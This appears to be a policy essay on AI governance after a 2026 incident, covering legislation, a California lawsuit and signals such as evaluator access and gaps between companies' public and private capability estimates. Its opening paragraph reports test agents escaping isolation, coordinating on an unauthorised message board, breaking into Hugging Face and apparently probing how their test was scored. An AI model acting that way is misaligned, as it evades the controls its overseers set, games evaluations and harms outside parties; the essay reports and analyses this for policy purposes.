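In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". According to METR's investigation that August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

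Politicians had a proposal ready, the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and one of them cited an AI system's escape that week, apparently this one. But the bill stayed in committee, and the slowdown the industry's leaders backed in September was voluntary.

California sued OpenAI under existing law on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If the state wins, every developer will have reason to isolate its tests better, just as the social media verdicts gave platforms reason to reconsider their designs. But a final judgment could take years, and several generations of models may appear before then.

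Parliament passed a safety law eleven weeks after the Armagh railway accident, but Congress has passed no such law in the more than four months since the break-in at Hugging Face. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody died in the break-in, and members of Congress have continued to disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. The break-in probably made a law more likely, but it is too soon to tell by how much.

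Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, as the creation of the United Nations required the Second World War. CFG also thinks serious incidents may have to precede meaningful international cooperation. Waiting for such an incident is reasonable if the first serious accident is bad enough to persuade governments and mild enough to recover from. Nobody can ensure that in advance, and a new law might have little left to control after an accident involving published weights.

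### Possible signals of this kind of closing

An observer could track several things that the four historical signals leave out. Nobody has tested any of them against past cases, and the last column gives a reason each might mislead.

| Possible signal | What to count | Late 2026 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' access | What outside evaluators may see, and how much they may publish | Eleven weeks at Anthropic; most of the key evidence redacted | Companies choose whom to admit |
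| Gap between internal and public models | Months from a model's first use inside a company to its release | Not public | A long gap may mean careful testing |
| Gap between public and private estimates | What a company tells the public and what it tells evaluators | Differed in Anthropic's August report | Both may be honest guesses |
| Lag of open models | Months until anyone can download an equally capable model | Some months | Benchmarks may flatter the followers |
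| Lawmaking time | Months from bill to duties, set against the pace of models | 10 to 51 months, against one doubling in about five | Many rules do not need updating |

Evaluators' access has grown so far. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts and other material, and a year later METR's staff spent weeks inside the company. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and other research, and that METR acknowledged it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. An observer should therefore keep separate records of what evaluators can see and what they can publish.

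The gap between internal and public models may be the most informative signal and is the hardest to observe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The sustained acceleration became clear only when unreleased models were included. The FRONTIER Act's public reports cover new models, but a legislator using this signal would also need to know about models that a company uses but has not released.

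A company's public and private estimates can also differ. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader would probably have imagined a smaller number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Early in November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra argued from METR's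 findings that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.
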